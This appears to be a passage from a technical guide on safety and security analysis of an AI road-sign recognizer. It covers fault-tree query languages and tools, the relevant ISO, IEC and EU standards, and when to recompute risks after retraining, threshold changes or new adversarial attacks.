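The AFDL paper contains eight queries about two real systems, Gridshield and the satellite ground segment. The queries show that the notation can express such questions, but Soltani and colleagues do not report the answers. Some of the answers follow from the Gridshield cut sets published in 2026. For example, one query asks whether jamming a single receiver is always enough to cause an overload while Gridshield is on. It is not, because three of the four receivers must fail.

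AFDL queries cannot yet cover the probability of a collision. Soltani and colleagues leave that to future work, along with a working tool and algorithms to answer the queries. The BFL paper includes algorithms, but only for fault trees without attacks or defenses. When the answer to a query is no, these algorithms can also show why. For example, if a reviewer proposes a cut set with an unnecessary event, the algorithm returns a smaller cut set.

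Analysts can also use BFL to test whether two branches are independent, by looking for a leaf that influences both. In a case study of COVID-19 on construction sites, Nicoletti and colleagues found that touching an infected object and touching an infected surface were not independent, because both depended on whether workers followed the outbreak procedures. The test finds only dependencies that someone has drawn in the tree, so it would show the vehicle's three cameras as independent until the analyst adds the icy windshield.

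Existing software covers parts of the task. PrimaVera, a Dutch research project, offers an early-stage Python tool for querying fault trees and attack trees. The tool's developers have tried it only on benchmarks. *QuADTool* (2024) presents a graphical editor for attack-defense trees that warns users about possible errors and incompatibilities before they export a model. A missing side-effect branch is unlikely to trigger such a warning, because a tree without one is still a valid attack-defense tree.

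Ordinary fault-tree programs can produce different cut sets and probabilities for the same tree. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) explains that some programs simplify the tree with Boolean rules, while others convert it into a binary decision diagram, a compact graph of all possible outcomes. Programs that compute prime implicants can also list unrealistic scenarios. Before using a program, an analyst can enter the side-effect formula, (A ∧ ¬D) ∨ (D ∧ F), and compare the output with the eight possible cases worked out by hand.

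The vehicle's tree has ten leaves and therefore 1,024 combinations, so a short script can evaluate all of them and answer each of the queries above without special software. Each additional leaf doubles the number of combinations, which makes this impractical for trees with many dozens of leaves.

### Standards and law

Several documents cover parts of the problem, and some are more binding than others. ISO standards are voluntary, so a manufacturer has to meet their requirements only if it claims conformity or if a law or contract requires it. Annexes labeled "informative" contain only guidance.

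The document closest to the running example is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It covers AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds, including AI that serves as a safety mechanism, so it can apply to a trained attack detector as well as to the recognizer. The main clauses include general requirements, but ISO considers the applications too varied for detailed ones. The document concentrates instead on how to build an assurance argument, which is a reasoned case with evidence that the AI in a particular vehicle is safe. A tree with side-effect branches and measured error rates can supply part of that evidence.

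ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard and risk analysis, which it leaves to work on the whole vehicle under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Its introduction also divides the risks from AI between those two standards. ISO 26262 is the basis for addressing malfunctions, such as an overheated computer that stops all the recognizers in an ensemble. Functional insufficiencies, where the system works as built but is not good enough for the situation, fall under ISO 21448. Examples include a retrained recognizer that misses a sign in front of a low sun and a false alarm on a snowy sign.

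The attack itself falls under ISO/SAE 21434. According to *Road vehicles cybersecurity engineering*, a summary by the British standards body BSI, the standard sets requirements for managing cybersecurity risk from concept to decommissioning but prescribes no particular technology. It therefore does not require a manufacturer to choose adversarial training or a detector. Wooderson (2025), in *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives*, listed two companion documents in preparation, ISO/SAE PAS 8475 on assurance levels and attack feasibility, and ISO/SAE TR 8477 on verification and validation.

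Side effects are easy to miss when separate teams handle security and safety. A security team working under ISO/SAE 21434 may record the benefit of adversarial training, while a safety team working under ISO 21448 records the extra misreadings it causes. Someone has to be responsible for putting both into one tree.

IEC's *Safety of machinery* (IEC TS 63074, 2023) deals with security threats that can stop a control system from keeping a machine safe. It has a clause on verifying and maintaining security countermeasures and an informative annex on events that should prompt a new risk assessment. The specification does not cover road vehicles, but the idea of listing such events in advance applies to them too.

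The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, NIST AI 100-2, is guidance that describes attacks and defenses and leaves the choice of defense to the developer. Article 15 of the EU AI Act is law, and it covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity together for AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. A defense can improve one of these properties while weakening another. Vehicles have their own type-approval rules, so a manufacturer needs to check how far Article 15 applies to a road-sign recognizer.

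An analysis should name the edition of each document it used, because documents change too. For example, ISO moved ISO/PAS 8800 to the stage "to be revised" on February 10, 2026, little more than a year after publication.

### When to recalculate

ISO/PAS 8800 has sections on periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument, field data, and the re-approval of retrained models. For the vehicle's tree, a calendar date is not enough, because a single software update can invalidate several leaves overnight. At least five events call for a new calculation:

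| Event | What to measure or estimate again | What is easy to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Developers retrain the recognizer | Ordinary misses, attack success, processing time | A detector that uses the recognizer's internal features may need a new threshold |
| Developers move a detection threshold | Detection rate and false-alarm rate | People may respond differently to more or fewer alarms |
| Someone publishes a new attack | Attack success, detection rate, attack rate | The attack may need a new leaf above or beside the existing defenses |
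| The vehicle enters a new operating area | Ordinary misses, false alarms, crossing traffic, close followers | Maps may be older there, and attacks more or less common |
| Alarms in the field differ from the estimate | False-alarm rate, attack rate | Too few alarms may mean that the detector has stopped working |

Moving a detector's threshold changes both its detection rate and its false alarm rate, and updating only the detection rate makes a more sensitive detector look better than it is. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, one threshold caught 46% of attacks with 0.1% false alarms, and another caught 90% with 4.3%. If those rates applied per encounter, switching to the more sensitive threshold would raise the break-even attack rate, above which a vehicle benefits from having the detector, from about 27 to about 600 per million encounters.

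Operators need a rule to tell a real change in the field alarm rate from chance. The running example assumes one false alarm in 1,000 encounters, so a fleet should log about 100 in 100,000 encounters. If the alarms are independent, the count will fall between about 80 and 120 in 95% of such periods. A count of 200 means the estimate was wrong or something has changed. If all the additional alarms are false and occur at different signs, the detector's break-even rate doubles from 14 to 28 attacks in a million. If most of them come from one junction, the operator should first send someone to look at the sign.

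Software can redraw part of a tree automatically. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (Pekaric, Groner and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source toolchain that generates attack-fault trees from models of a system's data flow, hardware and software. When a drone's control system switches components on or off, the toolchain can generate a new tree and pass it to Storm, a program that calculates failure probabilities.

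The toolchain handles changes in the vehicle's architecture better than changes in a trained model. Attack-fault trees have no defense nodes, and retraining can change the error rates without changing any component in the diagram. For attack probabilities, Pekaric and colleagues use a public score that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a known software flaw within a year of its disclosure. The score doesn't cover a new sticker pattern, so developers still have to print and test it. If they record the model version, test date and operating area beside each leaf, they can tell which old measurements they can keep.
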